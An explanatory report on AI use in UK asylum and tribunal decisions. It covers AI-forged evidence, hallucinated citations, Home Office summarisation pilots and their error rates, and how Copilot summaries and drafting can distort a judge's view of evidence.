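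That sentence was a chatbot's message to its user. When the judge asked about it, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had not spotted the sentence before filing the letter. The Home Office's representative did not argue that the translation made the evidence less reliable, given that a person had checked it. He argued instead that YR had said more about the appellant's activities than the appellant himself had, an objection that would apply equally if YR had written the letter in English.

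A Copilot summary of the letter would probably have left out the clue, an offer to reformat the document, because it has nothing to do with Egyptian politics. A judge who read only the summary would then have had no reason to ask how YR produced the letter. The summary would probably have kept the word "distinguished", and only someone who could read the Arabic would know whether YR or ChatGPT had chosen it. The word can matter in an asylum appeal because the police might take more interest in a distinguished member than in an ordinary one.

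The same month, the Upper Tribunal warned that AI models' ability to generate documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system". It had examined ten appeals with signs of abuse and used its decisions in five of them to give judges detailed guidance. The appellants had applied under the EU Settlement Scheme, typically as relatives of European nationals living in the UK. These were not asylum cases, but the same tribunal hears both kinds. The judges had seen authentic-looking bank statements, money transfer records, residence cards, birth and death certificates and emails that turned out not to be genuine. They dismissed the five appeals.

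Rose reports several other features the cases shared. Evidence often arrived just before the hearing or decision, and nobody had sent it to the Home Office. First-tier judges, unaware that the Home Office did not have it, often allowed the appeals. The same email addresses appeared in applications by people with no apparent connection to each other. Almost all the appellants represented themselves.

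The phrase "existential threat" is stronger than these facts support. The judges established that documents were false, but that does not prove AI made them, and people forged bank statements long before language models existed. AI does make forgery easier, because producing a convincing set of papers no longer takes much skill. The tribunal said that suspected use of AI is not by itself a sign of fraud, and that AI can really help people without lawyers. A judge who treated every polished letter as suspect would wrong many honest appellants like the one in the Egyptian case.

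Copilot would summarise a forged bank statement as if it were genuine. It would list the payments, put them in the timeline and perhaps note that they support the appellant's claim to depend on a relative. The Home Office is the party most likely to challenge such statements, but in these cases it had not received them.

### A policy note that nobody could find

The Home Office's own papers can be wrong in the same way. In July 2026 the Guardian covered the case of a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child from a forced underage marriage, rape and other extreme violence. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* adds that she feared her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her. The Home Office's letter refusing her claim relied on a country policy and information note, a document that describes conditions in a country for the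 department's decision-makers. The note supposedly dated from July 2021 and showed that Morocco was safe for her.

According to a summary of Taylor's (2026) Guardian report, *Home Office used ‘AI hallucinated’ information to refuse asylum claim, judge suggests*, neither the tribunal nor the Home Office's own country information team could find the note or confirm that it had existed. A senior Upper Tribunal judge said that relying on a nonexistent document would be a serious procedural irregularity, like relying on bogus evidence.

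The judge also said the reference showed signs of AI use, an inference from how it looked. This is reasonable because hallucinated references usually have a plausible title and date but point to a document that nobody can find. The Home Office also uses AI tools to summarise interviews and search its country policies, as Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* describes. But an official could have produced the same reference without AI, by misremembering a date or describing an internal paper as a published note.

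The department later supplied unpublished internal guidance. Even if the official had meant that document, the letter would have been wrong, because the guidance did not conclude that Morocco was safe for women in her position. Taylor reports that it mentioned child marriage, the lack of an explicit offence of marital rape and the risks to women who report abuse. So the woman had a strong answer to the refusal whether or not anyone had used AI. Her appeal was ongoing when the Guardian wrote about it.

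A senior prosecutor similarly relied on a nonexistent judgment when she decided to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at 11. His lawyers found the error after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed its written record of the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not changed the outcome. Unlike the boy, many asylum appellants have nobody to check citations for them, and may assume that an official letter cites real documents.

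### How many false citations there are

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a public tracker of UK cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations. It had reached 100 entries by 28 October, up from the two or three cases he knew of in February 2025 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He provisionally assigns 24 entries to employment tribunals, 21 to the First-tier Tribunal, 17 to the High Court and 16 to the Upper Tribunal. The First-tier and Upper Tribunal figures cover all their chambers, including those that handle tax and benefits, so they are not counts of immigration cases.

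People without lawyers account for 64 of the entries. Lee includes unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves in this group. Lawyers and their teams account for 18, and the other 18 are mixed or unclear. Nobody knows how many arguments each group wrote with AI or how often the other side checked them, so these counts do not show that people without lawyers make more mistakes per case.

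Lee's 100 entries include suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. One judgment can also produce more than one entry. But a false citation enters the collection only if somebody notices it and Lee hears about it. *Y (China)*, for example, had already helped to win permission to appeal before Blundell asked to see the paragraph. The rise from two or three to 100 therefore reflects a mixture of more invented cases and more people looking for them, although the Upper Tribunal did see a considerable increase in its own work in the second half of 2025.

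A count of false citations is also a poor guide to how common forged certificates and mistranslated letters are, because these are harder to spot. Anyone can look up a case number, but there is no public database for checking whether a Moroccan birth certificate is genuine.

### What the file alone can reveal

With web access disabled, Copilot can compare the documents with each other and with what the model learned in training. This is enough to raise suspicion of some of these faults, but rarely enough to confirm them or rule them out.

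| Fault | What the file might reveal | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A mismatch between its name, court and date | A case law database |
| Real case cited for the wrong point | Nothing, unless the judgment is in the bundle | The judgment |
| Chatbot text left in a letter | The stray sentence | Questions to the witness |
| Mistranslation | The error, if the bundle includes the original | A qualified translator |
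| Forged bank statement | Sums that do not add up | The bank |
| Same email address in unrelated appeals | Nothing | The tribunal's records |
| Nonexistent policy note | That the note is missing from the bundle | The Home Office's country information team |

The Munir grounds contained a clue of the first kind. They cited *Patel (mandatory refusal – fairness)* as a Court of Appeal case, but Blundell observed that the title looked like that of an Upper Tribunal decision. A judge could find this mismatch by asking a model to look for oddities. The same check could also have shown that one of the substitutes Rahman offered for *Y (China)* was a 2001 European judgment, which he cited on a statute passed in 2004. The name *Y (China)* was a much weaker clue, because the Court of Appeal does hear asylum cases with names like that.

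Having Copilot list every case and policy document that the parties cite is safer than asking it whether a case exists. The judge or a member of staff can then look up the cases on the National Archives' free case law website and ask the Home Office for any missing policy note. Rahman's lunch break shows what can happen when someone asks a chatbot to confirm a case that a chatbot invented. Newer models are better at indicating that they do not recognise a name, but they can also fail to recognise a genuine decision that was rare or absent in their training data.

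A judge who looks things up outside the file also risks treating a party unfairly. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a disability benefits case, a First-tier panel did its own research and used the result to decide whether to believe the appellant. The result was wrong, and the panel had not given the appellant a chance to comment on it. The Upper Tribunal held that this was unfair. An immigration judge who searched for a witness's employer or a foreign newspaper report could make the same mistake.

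In the Munir case, Blundell listed each authority he could not find, wrote that he might be wrong about any or all of them, and ordered the firm to identify the author so that he could ask for an explanation.

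## Summarising the evidence before the hearing

An inaccurate summary can mislead a judge about a case even when every document in the file is genuine. There is still a good argument for using summaries. According to Eastern Eye, Dingemans said in the training video that judges who use them arrive at the hearing better prepared and on top of the issues. An asylum file can run to hundreds of pages in no useful order, and a judge who starts from an outline knows what to look for. An outline also helps a judge who returns to a case after an adjournment. The Administrative Justice Council (2026) sees AI as a natural extension of the tribunals' digital reform and lists document review and evidence management among its possible uses.

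Copilot's omissions should be compared with those of a judge who reads 600 pages the evening before a hearing, since that judge will skim some pages and miss things too.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose the man in the invented appeal told the Home Office interviewer, "My cousin said the police came to the house, I think twice." His witness statement mentions "at least two visits". A summary can get this evidence wrong in five ways.

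| Error | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Invention | Police came to the house and beat his cousin. |
| Omission | Nothing about the visits. |
| Wrong attribution | The appellant saw the police come to the house. |
| Lost qualification | Police came to the house twice. |
| False inconsistency | The appellant has changed his account of how often the police came. |

Invented details are the easiest errors to catch. If a summary invents a beating, a judge who checks the interview record will not find it. Omissions are harder to notice because the summary gives the judge nothing to look up. Wrong attribution can cause harm at the hearing. If the summary attributes someone else's beating to the appellant, the judge may ask him what the officers looked like, and he will have no answer because he was not there.

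A summary can also mislead more subtly, by dropping qualifications. A checklist for grading summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes checks for dropped words such as "may" or "appears to", and for speculation presented as fact. In an asylum file, the strength of the evidence often depends on such words. Doctors who examine torture survivors usually grade each scar under the Istanbul Protocol, a UN manual, on a scale that includes "consistent with" the patient's account, "highly consistent" and "diagnostic of". If a patient reports a beating, "consistent with" means that the beating could have caused the scar, but so could many other things. A summary that turned this into "the doctor confirmed the beating" would overstate the patient's case, and one that reduced "highly consistent" to "consistent" would weaken it.

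A summary can overstate evidence about a country by turning "some organisers in the capital face arrest" into "activists face arrest". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines summaries that turn restricted conclusions into general ones, and treats any such change as a problem if the user asked only for a summary.

### From case outline to list of issues

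For a case outline, the judge would give Copilot the refusal letter, the appeal form and any skeleton argument. Copilot would return a page on who the appellant is, what he fears and why the Home Office refused him. The main danger is wrong attribution. The refusal letter may be the best-organised account of the claim in the file, but its author disbelieved the appellant. If the outline relies heavily on the letter and omits "the Home Office considers that", the judge's first view of the case will present the Home Office's opinions as fact. An outline based mostly on the skeleton argument would favour the appellant.

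Indexing the bundle is the safest of the tasks because anyone can check the listed documents, dates and page numbers against the bundle. Copilot may still merge two letters into one entry, or give the PDF page number when the parties use the printed one. A missing entry is worse, because a judge who navigates by the index will never open the document. If the software cannot read a handwritten letter, the index may omit it. If the software passes only selected passages of a long file to the model, the index cannot be complete, although it may look complete.

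A 1,200-word summary of a 600-page bundle is about half of one per cent of the bundle's length, so Copilot leaves out nearly everything. In an asylum case, country reports can fill much of the bundle and repeat one another, while the fact that decides the case may appear only once, such as in a note by the appellant's GP.

To build a chronology, Copilot has to find the events in the documents and date each one. People often do not remember events by date, so an appellant may say "after the harvest". Appellants may also use another calendar. The Ethiopian calendar is seven or eight years behind the British one, and the Iranian year 1402 began in March 2023. A table with a date column encourages the model to enter a date even when the evidence does not give a clear one. The model can also confuse the date of an event with the date of the document that mentions it.

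To get a list of issues, the judge gives Copilot the refusal letter, the skeleton argument and the Home Office's review of its decision. Copilot then writes numbered questions, such as whether the police detained the appellant and whether he could live safely in another city. If the Home Office accepted in its review that he was detained, a list based only on the refusal letter will wrongly treat the detention as disputed. If the list omits relocation and the judge does not notice, the decision may omit it too, which could be an error of law. The wording of a question can also prejudge the answer. For example, "Whether the appellant's inconsistent evidence about his arrest damages his credibility" assumes that the evidence is inconsistent.

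### An invented example: how "maybe March" becomes a contradiction

In this invented example, the Home Office interviewer asks the man when the police arrested him. He replies, "After the protest. Maybe March, I am not sure of the month." A year later, his witness statement reads, "I now believe it was early May 2023, because my brother has found a message he sent to our aunt that week." The two accounts are consistent, because he was unsure at the interview and the message later settled the date.

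The judge uploads both documents and asks for a chronology. Copilot produces these two entries:

- March 2023: police arrest the appellant (interview, question 47)
- May 2023: police arrest the appellant (witness statement, paragraph 12)

Both references are correct, and a judge who quickly checks question 47 will see the word "March". But the chronology leaves out "maybe" and "I am not sure", which explain why the dates differ. When the judge asks for a list of issues, Copilot includes "whether the appellant's inconsistent dates for his arrest damage his credibility".

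At the hearing, the judge asks the man why he told the Home Office that the arrest was in March. The man, speaking through an interpreter about an interview long ago, says he never gave a month. He did give one, so there is now a real inconsistency on the record. The judge doubts the arrest, gives the brother's message little weight, and finds that the man has not shown on the balance of probabilities that he fears persecution.

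The Home Office's representative might have raised the dates anyway. The judge would then have heard the point as one side's argument, to be checked against the interview record, instead of reading it in their own notes as an established fact.

### The Home Office pilots

The closest published measurements come from the Home Office, whose caseworkers use two AI tools when deciding asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group says both use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

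The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each. The department tried the summary tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, the first in May and June and the second in September and October, at two units that were available to take part. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 in the comparison group each time. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and caseworkers with summaries reviewed them 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office puts the saving at 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

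Technical specialists read every summary before it was used in the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore measured time savings and decision quality without them. Quality checks on a sample of cases found similar shares of sound decisions in both groups, but could not show how caseworkers would have handled the faulty summaries.

Only 26 caseworkers responded to the survey after the first phase, and the Home Office excluded the six responses from the second. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were therefore probably six people. 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The designers wanted to keep the pilot simple, so the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time.

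The policy search pilot ran from October to December 2024, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30 colleagues. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and said that 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. Of 39 survey respondents, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. These are users' opinions, and the evaluation gives no measured error rate for the tool. The notes condense other reports, so a qualification in the original report could be lost either when the notes are written or when the tool uses them to answer a caseworker's query.

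### The 2026 checks

All caseworkers have had policy search since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Once the summary tool was in general use, specialists checked only a sample of its output. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the results from a freedom of information reply, in which 139 of 203 summaries passed, 45 failed and 19 are unexplained. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

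| | Pilot, 2024 | General use, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review; 15% failed again at the second |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for getting oriented in the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' view that both 2026 rates are significantly higher than the pilot's. The comparison is imperfect because the grounds for failure changed. Assessors also score relevance, which covers whether a summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a poor relevance score cannot fail a summary. An assessor might call a summary with a big gap "not useful", so some omissions probably count, but a readable summary that lacks one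 decisive fact could still pass. The 2026 test therefore looks more lenient on omissions than the pilot's, even though more summaries failed it.

Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. The group assumed 17,515 cases a month, or some 70,000 over four months. That looks too high, since only about 40,000 people were waiting for a first decision in June. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how many summaries the tool produced, but if it produced 20,000, the specialists checked 1% of them.

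Either share is too small to stop bad summaries from reaching caseworkers, but a sample of 203 is large enough to estimate how common they are. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, which is not clear, the failure rate at first review was probably between 17% and 28%. Illingworth found that a dedicated inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months.

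The Home Office told WIRED magazine that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. It also said that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). In April, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a case before deciding it, and that specialists were still testing the policy search tool (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026). By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

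Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original documents. A caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary. Illingworth argues that caseworkers save the 23 minutes only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. That is a little too strong, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. But a third of the time is a lot to save if caseworkers still read every page with the same care.

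The effect on the whole system is also unclear. Since April 2026, caseworkers have made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than a year earlier, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%, according to Open Rights Group's analysis. The queue had halved in a year, which may explain much of the fall in decisions but does not obviously explain the longer wait.

Asylum decisions had serious faults before caseworkers used the summary tool routinely. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled decisions from the year to May 2025. That figure isn't comparable with the 22%, because a decision involves much more than a summary. But the high error rate makes the pilot's finding that quality did not change less reassuring.

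More evidence may come from the borders inspectorate, which has asked Open Rights Group for information as it chooses next year's inspections. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that forces the Home Office to change the model behind its tools, all these figures will apply to a system that caseworkers no longer use.

### From one interview to a whole bundle

A judge cannot take 9% or 22% as the error rate of Copilot's summaries, because the instructions and documents are different and the model may be too. In an interview transcript, one person answers questions in order. A bundle contains evidence from witnesses, doctors and officials who wrote at different times for different purposes, so a model has more chances to attribute a statement to the wrong person. The opportunities to find a false inconsistency also grow faster than the number of documents. Five documents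 that mention the arrest make ten pairs to compare, and ten documents make 45.

Judges also have help that caseworkers lack. A skeleton argument and the Home Office's review identify the facts in dispute, and at the hearing both sides can correct any misunderstanding the judge voices. The judge can also question the appellant directly. These safeguards are weakest when the appellant has no lawyer.

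Some weaknesses carry over directly, because the interview record goes into the appeal bundle. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds to the risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. Errors in the Home Office's own summary can also carry over. If it changed "maybe March" to "March" and the caseworker repeated this in the refusal letter, Copilot would be summarising an official document that gave the firm date.

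McNall, the tax judge who used Copilot in 2025, chose a case that suited it. He had to decide whether the tax authority must disclose certain documents, and he did so without a hearing. He treated Copilot's summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. Legal Futures reported that he also stressed that he had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. Judges in asylum appeals often do have to decide whether someone is honest.

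### Tests on long legal files

In tests on other long legal files, models leave out details more often than they invent them. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 American court cases, mostly filed in 2025 and ranging from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties, the filing date and the court's rulings. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured 55% of the checklist details in the experts' summaries, and 67% of the details it gave matched the experts'. Its combined score was 59.1 out of 100.

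The other 33% included correct details that the expert had left out, which also counted against the model. Some of the models' omissions were due to their shorter summaries. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. A judge who wants more detail can ask for a longer summary.

The models' omissions are more worrying for asylum cases. Gemini was almost perfect on filing dates, but the leading models did very badly on settlements and related cases, which are rare and usually appear near the end of the documents. The GP's note in the man's bundle is that kind of item. Gemini's score also fell by about a tenth between the shortest and longest cases, and a 600-page bundle, at 320,000 tokens, is towards the long end.

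Dou and colleagues had models work through each case in pieces, updating a checklist as they went. This method recovered 28 percentage points more of the experts' details than the leading models' ordinary summaries did, but early mistakes tended to remain at the end. A judge could do something similar by uploading one document at a time, though this would take longer.

*Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) is closer to asylum work. It used a small model, Qwen3.5, to search Canadian decisions for refugee claims that people had made late. A much stronger model gave the same label to about 95% of the claims that Qwen3.5 labelled late. But Qwen3.5 found only 37 of the 46 late claims that the stronger model identified, and marked most of the other nine as unclear. For a judge, an "unclear" label is a much better mistake than a wrong date because it gives the judge a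 reason to open the document.

AI summaries still sometimes contain invented details, often as small additions to a true fact. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give the example of a summary of sworn testimony that described a $10 million life insurance policy. The transcript supported the amount but did not specify life insurance. Their prototype links each fact to a page and line of the transcript so that a lawyer can find such additions quickly.

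*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) offers evidence from medicine on how summaries lose qualifications. The researchers used a small, older model to summarise the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. The summaries had proportionally fewer conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I wonder", and fewer words about time. A second model identified 63 of the 64 misleading videos from the full transcripts, but only 32 from the summaries. The researchers suggest that summarising made the misleading videos look more coherent and authoritative. Judges may be harder to fool than that model, but the result suggests that a summary could make a false asylum claim more convincing, as well as making an honest one look contradictory.

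### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Newer models handle dates better. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese legal cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, put four events in the right order 45% of the time. Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model of about the same size, scored 85%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 98%. GPT-5.4 was equally good at counting the days between two events.

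It scored lower, at 85%, when it had to find the event closest to a given one or every event between two others. A chronology has to be complete, so it depends on this skill. Letting the models reason before answering helped some more than others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 74% to 89% on this task, while GPT-5.4 rose only to 86%. Court cases of this kind usually set out the facts in order with clear dates, so an interview record full of uncertain answers would be a harder test.

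A model can handle dates well and still reach an unsound conclusion. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) asked four models whether claims in UK employment cases had met their deadlines. The strongest model gave a verdict that contradicted its own working in two of its seven answers. When a model extracted the dates and ordinary software did the calculation, the result was right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for models that answered directly.

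There is weaker evidence that newer models omit less. In the GAVEL tests, GPT-5 scored 54.7 on the checklist, compared with 53.8 for the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored about five points lower on the shortest cases but eight points higher on the longest. Both models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably score higher, though the judges' Copilot may not use one of them.

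Even a stronger model will leave out most of a 600-page bundle if a judge asks for a three-page summary. The judge can reduce the risk by asking instead for, say, every passage about the arrest, quoted word for word with page numbers. In the invented appeal, such a request would have put "Maybe March, I am not sure of the month" beside "I now believe it was early May", along with the man's reason for changing his mind.

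## Drafting the decision and having it reviewed by AI

Once the hearing is over, text that Copilot wrote beforehand can become part of the decision. The decision template is not public, but going by Eastern Eye's account and the usual contents of a tribunal decision, the work probably divides like this:

| Part of the decision | Who probably writes the first version |
|---|---|
| Headings and standard paragraphs on the law | The author of the template |
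| Background | Copilot, from the refusal letter and appeal form |
| List of issues | Copilot, from both sides' written arguments |
| Written evidence and arguments | Copilot, from the bundles |
| Evidence given at the hearing | The judge, from notes or a transcript |
| Findings and reasons | The judge, by typing or dictating |
| Changes after the AI review | The judge, in response to Copilot's comments |

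### From template to final text

In the invented appeal, the judge could have much of the decision drafted before the man answers any questions at the hearing, and would then have to update it. If the man explains at the hearing how his brother's message settled the date of the arrest, and the judge forgets to revise the summary, the decision will describe his evidence as it stood before the hearing.

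The findings should be entirely the judge's. If the judge dictates them and software types them, which is the use HMCTS described, the words are still the judge's own. Authorship is less clear if the judge gives Copilot rough notes and asks for a polished paragraph. From the notes "arrest not accepted, dates, message produced late", Copilot might write that the man probably obtained the message to strengthen a weak claim. Copilot would then have added a reason to the judge's conclusion, and a judge who agrees with the result may not notice that the reason is new. The reported ban on AI analysis should rule this out.

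Copilot can also suggest what to remove before publication. Asylum decisions usually omit the appellant's name, but a village, a date and a brother's job may together identify him. Legal Futures' *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies* reports that Sir Colin Birss told the City of London Law Society that AI had spotted such combinations, including details that did not obviously need removing. The judge accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the suggestions do not affect the outcome of the case.

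Copilot reportedly reviews the finished draft using summaries of the evidence and submissions. If these are the summaries from before the hearing, the review will have the same gaps. If a summary left out a GP's note, the draft probably does too, and Copilot will not flag the omission. A chronology that lists "March" and "May" but omits the man's "maybe" will also seem to support a draft finding that he was inconsistent.

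The judge can make the review more useful by uploading the original interview record, the witness statement and notes of the hearing. Without the notes, Copilot may report that the decision omits a point the Home Office dropped at the hearing. A judge who announces the decision at the hearing, as the First-tier Tribunal (2024) allows in its Practice Direction, has no time for a review.

### Where drafting becomes analysis

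Officially, judges may use AI to help with drafting but not with analysis. In its October 2026 position statement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Dingley's summary, judicial guidance likewise treats AI as a support for judges' direct engagement with the evidence, not a substitute for it. Much of what Copilot does for judges falls between clear drafting, such as numbering paragraphs, and clear analysis, such as deciding whether an appellant told the truth.

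Section 32 of the 2022 Act fixes the main questions, but someone has to break them down into a list of issues. Copilot could list "whether the police detained the appellant" and treat the dates as one piece of evidence, or it could list the dates as a separate issue. If it lists them separately, the dates get their own heading in the template and the judge has to write a finding under it. A discrepancy that deserved one sentence can then become a separate reason to disbelieve the appellant.

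The parties can agree the issues themselves, so that Copilot does not have to choose them. The barristers' chambers 4KBW (2024) explains that after an interim hearing, the tribunal must give the parties an order recording any agreed issues and concessions. The chambers hoped that judges would use these hearings to make the Home Office clarify its reasons for opposing an appeal, which are often unclear. Copying the issues from such an order is clerical work, but listing them without one involves some analysis, whether the judge or Copilot does it.

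In *Mibanga* (2005), the Court of Appeal found an error of law because an adjudicator had disbelieved an asylum seeker before considering the medical evidence. Later rulings made clear that the order of the paragraphs does not matter by itself, as long as the judge weighed everything together. But a template can make the *Mibanga* mistake more likely. If Copilot puts the conflicting dates under "credibility" and the medical report on the scars three headings later, a judge who works down the page may have made up their mind before reading the report.

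Describing testimony can also involve a judgement. "The appellant gave different dates" is a description, but "the appellant gave inconsistent dates" implies that he contradicted himself. The second sentence looks like a summary in a section headed "evidence", but in the findings it would be a reason for dismissing the appeal. A ban on analysis will not stop a model from choosing the word "inconsistent". The judge can avoid the problem by asking the model to quote both passages in which the appellant gave the dates.

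The hardest case comes at the review stage. Suppose the judge has rejected the man's account, and Copilot's review shows that the draft omits the GP's note about his scars. The judge might reread the note, reconsider the whole account and perhaps allow the appeal, which would be an excellent use of the tool. But the judge might instead add, "I have considered the GP's note but give it little weight", and sign. The decision would then look complete, although the note played no part in the judge's thinking.

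The added sentence could also make the decision harder to challenge. Lindblom (2024), in *Practice Direction from the Senior President of Tribunals*, wrote that a challenge to a tribunal's reasons should succeed only if the appeal body cannot understand the tribunal's thinking on the findings that matter. The Upper Tribunal will read that the judge considered the note and discounted it, but it cannot tell from the decision that the judge added the sentence after a prompt.

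Adding reasons late can be proper. In *English v Emery Reimbold* (2002), the Court of Appeal encouraged civil judges to supply missing reasons when a losing party points out a gap. There, though, the parties know who raised the point and when. Under Lindblom's direction, a judge also need not respond to every omission Copilot finds, since reasons can be adequate without covering every step.

### The comparison with clerks and templates

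The argument against calling all this "drafting" is that Copilot influences what judges notice, and judges decide on the basis of what they notice. Alsherif and Deen similarly argue that the Home Office's tools can leave out facts that matter to a decision, because the tools write new text instead of just retrieving existing passages. Even if a judge makes every finding personally, Copilot may have selected, ordered and worded the questions the judge answers.

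Defenders can reply that judges have always had this kind of help. Clerks and judicial assistants check judgments, legal officers prepare files, and barristers propose lists of issues. Templates also predate Copilot. A guide to writing reasons from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2016) sets out a standard order for tribunals to follow, starting with identifying the issues.

Judges have also copied other people's words, sometimes too heavily. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a judge took the winning barrister's closing submissions as a Word file, edited them lightly and issued the result as his judgment. *Electronic plagiarism?* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) reports that the losing side showed 94% of the text came from the barrister. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" but dismissed the appeal, because the judge had added just enough of his own writing to show that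 he had engaged with the losing side's case.

According to New Law Journal's *Judgment* (2013), the court held that judges may make extensive use of a barrister's text, even in the reasoning that decides the case, if they acknowledge it. They must also show that they considered the other side's arguments and exercised independent judgment. Chong takes a stricter view in *Justice Shortchanged*, arguing that when a judgment largely reproduces one side's prose, the other side has good reason to feel ignored, even if the judge names the source and reaches a sound result.

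*Crinion* is good support for the view that a judge need not personally write every word, but weaker support for Copilot's part in an asylum decision. The Crinions had seen the barrister's submissions and could answer them, and they could later measure how much the judge had copied. An asylum appellant normally sees neither Copilot's summary nor its comments on the draft. But Copilot's text is not advocacy for the Home Office, so it should be less one-sided than a barrister's submissions, unless it draws mainly on the refusal letter.

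The comparison with clerks also has limits. A judge can ask a clerk why the list leaves out relocation and get a truthful account. Copilot will also give an explanation, but it generates that text afresh, so the explanation may not match what caused the omission. A tendency to write "inconsistent" could also affect the cases of every judge who uses Copilot, rather than those of the one judge a clerk works for.

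So the reply rebuts the claim that such help is improper, but not the claim that it can change results, as a bad clerk also could.

### Evans v HMRC

The best-documented use of Copilot in a tribunal decision comes from a tax case, the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Judge Christopher McNall, a practising barrister who sits part-time, had to decide which documents the tax authority, HMRC, must disclose in 11 linked appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. He said at the end of the decision that he had used AI, mainly to summarise the documents, not for legal research.

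Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described this as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The headline slightly overstates McNall's own account. He wrote that he treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", which suggests that some of Copilot's wording remains in the decision, but he did not mark which. It is most likely to be in the paragraphs that list the five categories of documents requested and HMRC's objections. He described the evaluation, the weighing of arguments and the terms of the order as entirely his own.

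McNall gave reasons why the case suited AI, and an asylum appeal that turns on credibility fails nearly all of them.

| | *Evans* | Asylum appeal that turns on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A separate procedural question | Whether the appellant needs protection |
| Hearing | None, by agreement | Usually one |
| Each side's case | Entirely in writing | Partly in answers given at the hearing |
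| Oral evidence | None | The appellant's, often through an interpreter |
| Honesty | Not in issue | Often decisive |

He could have added that each side had two barristers, who were well placed to notice a mistake in his account of their arguments. A mistake would also have been easier to correct, since the appeals themselves were still to come.

Even in this favourable case, a summary could easily have hidden an important dispute over whether HMRC had already made a reasonable search. HMRC maintained that it had. McNall had read the submissions closely enough to doubt this, partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and he ordered a further search. A summary that dropped "HMRC contends" would have stated HMRC's claim as fact.

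The judge's reasons in *Evans* do not bind immigration judges, but some of their work is similar. For example, an application to submit evidence late may not need a hearing. In some appeals, the Home Office accepts the appellant's account and disputes only whether he could live safely elsewhere in his country. Copilot's summaries are less risky in these cases than in one that depends on exactly what someone said, such as "March" or "maybe March".

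The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's April 2025 guidance only introduced Copilot Chat as a tool now available to judges, so McNall overstated it when he wrote that the guidance "mandated" its use. He also relied on Lindblom's instruction to make full use of available tools for producing decisions quickly. The passage he quoted does not mention AI, although the barrister Brendan McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, thinks the instruction clearly covers AI.

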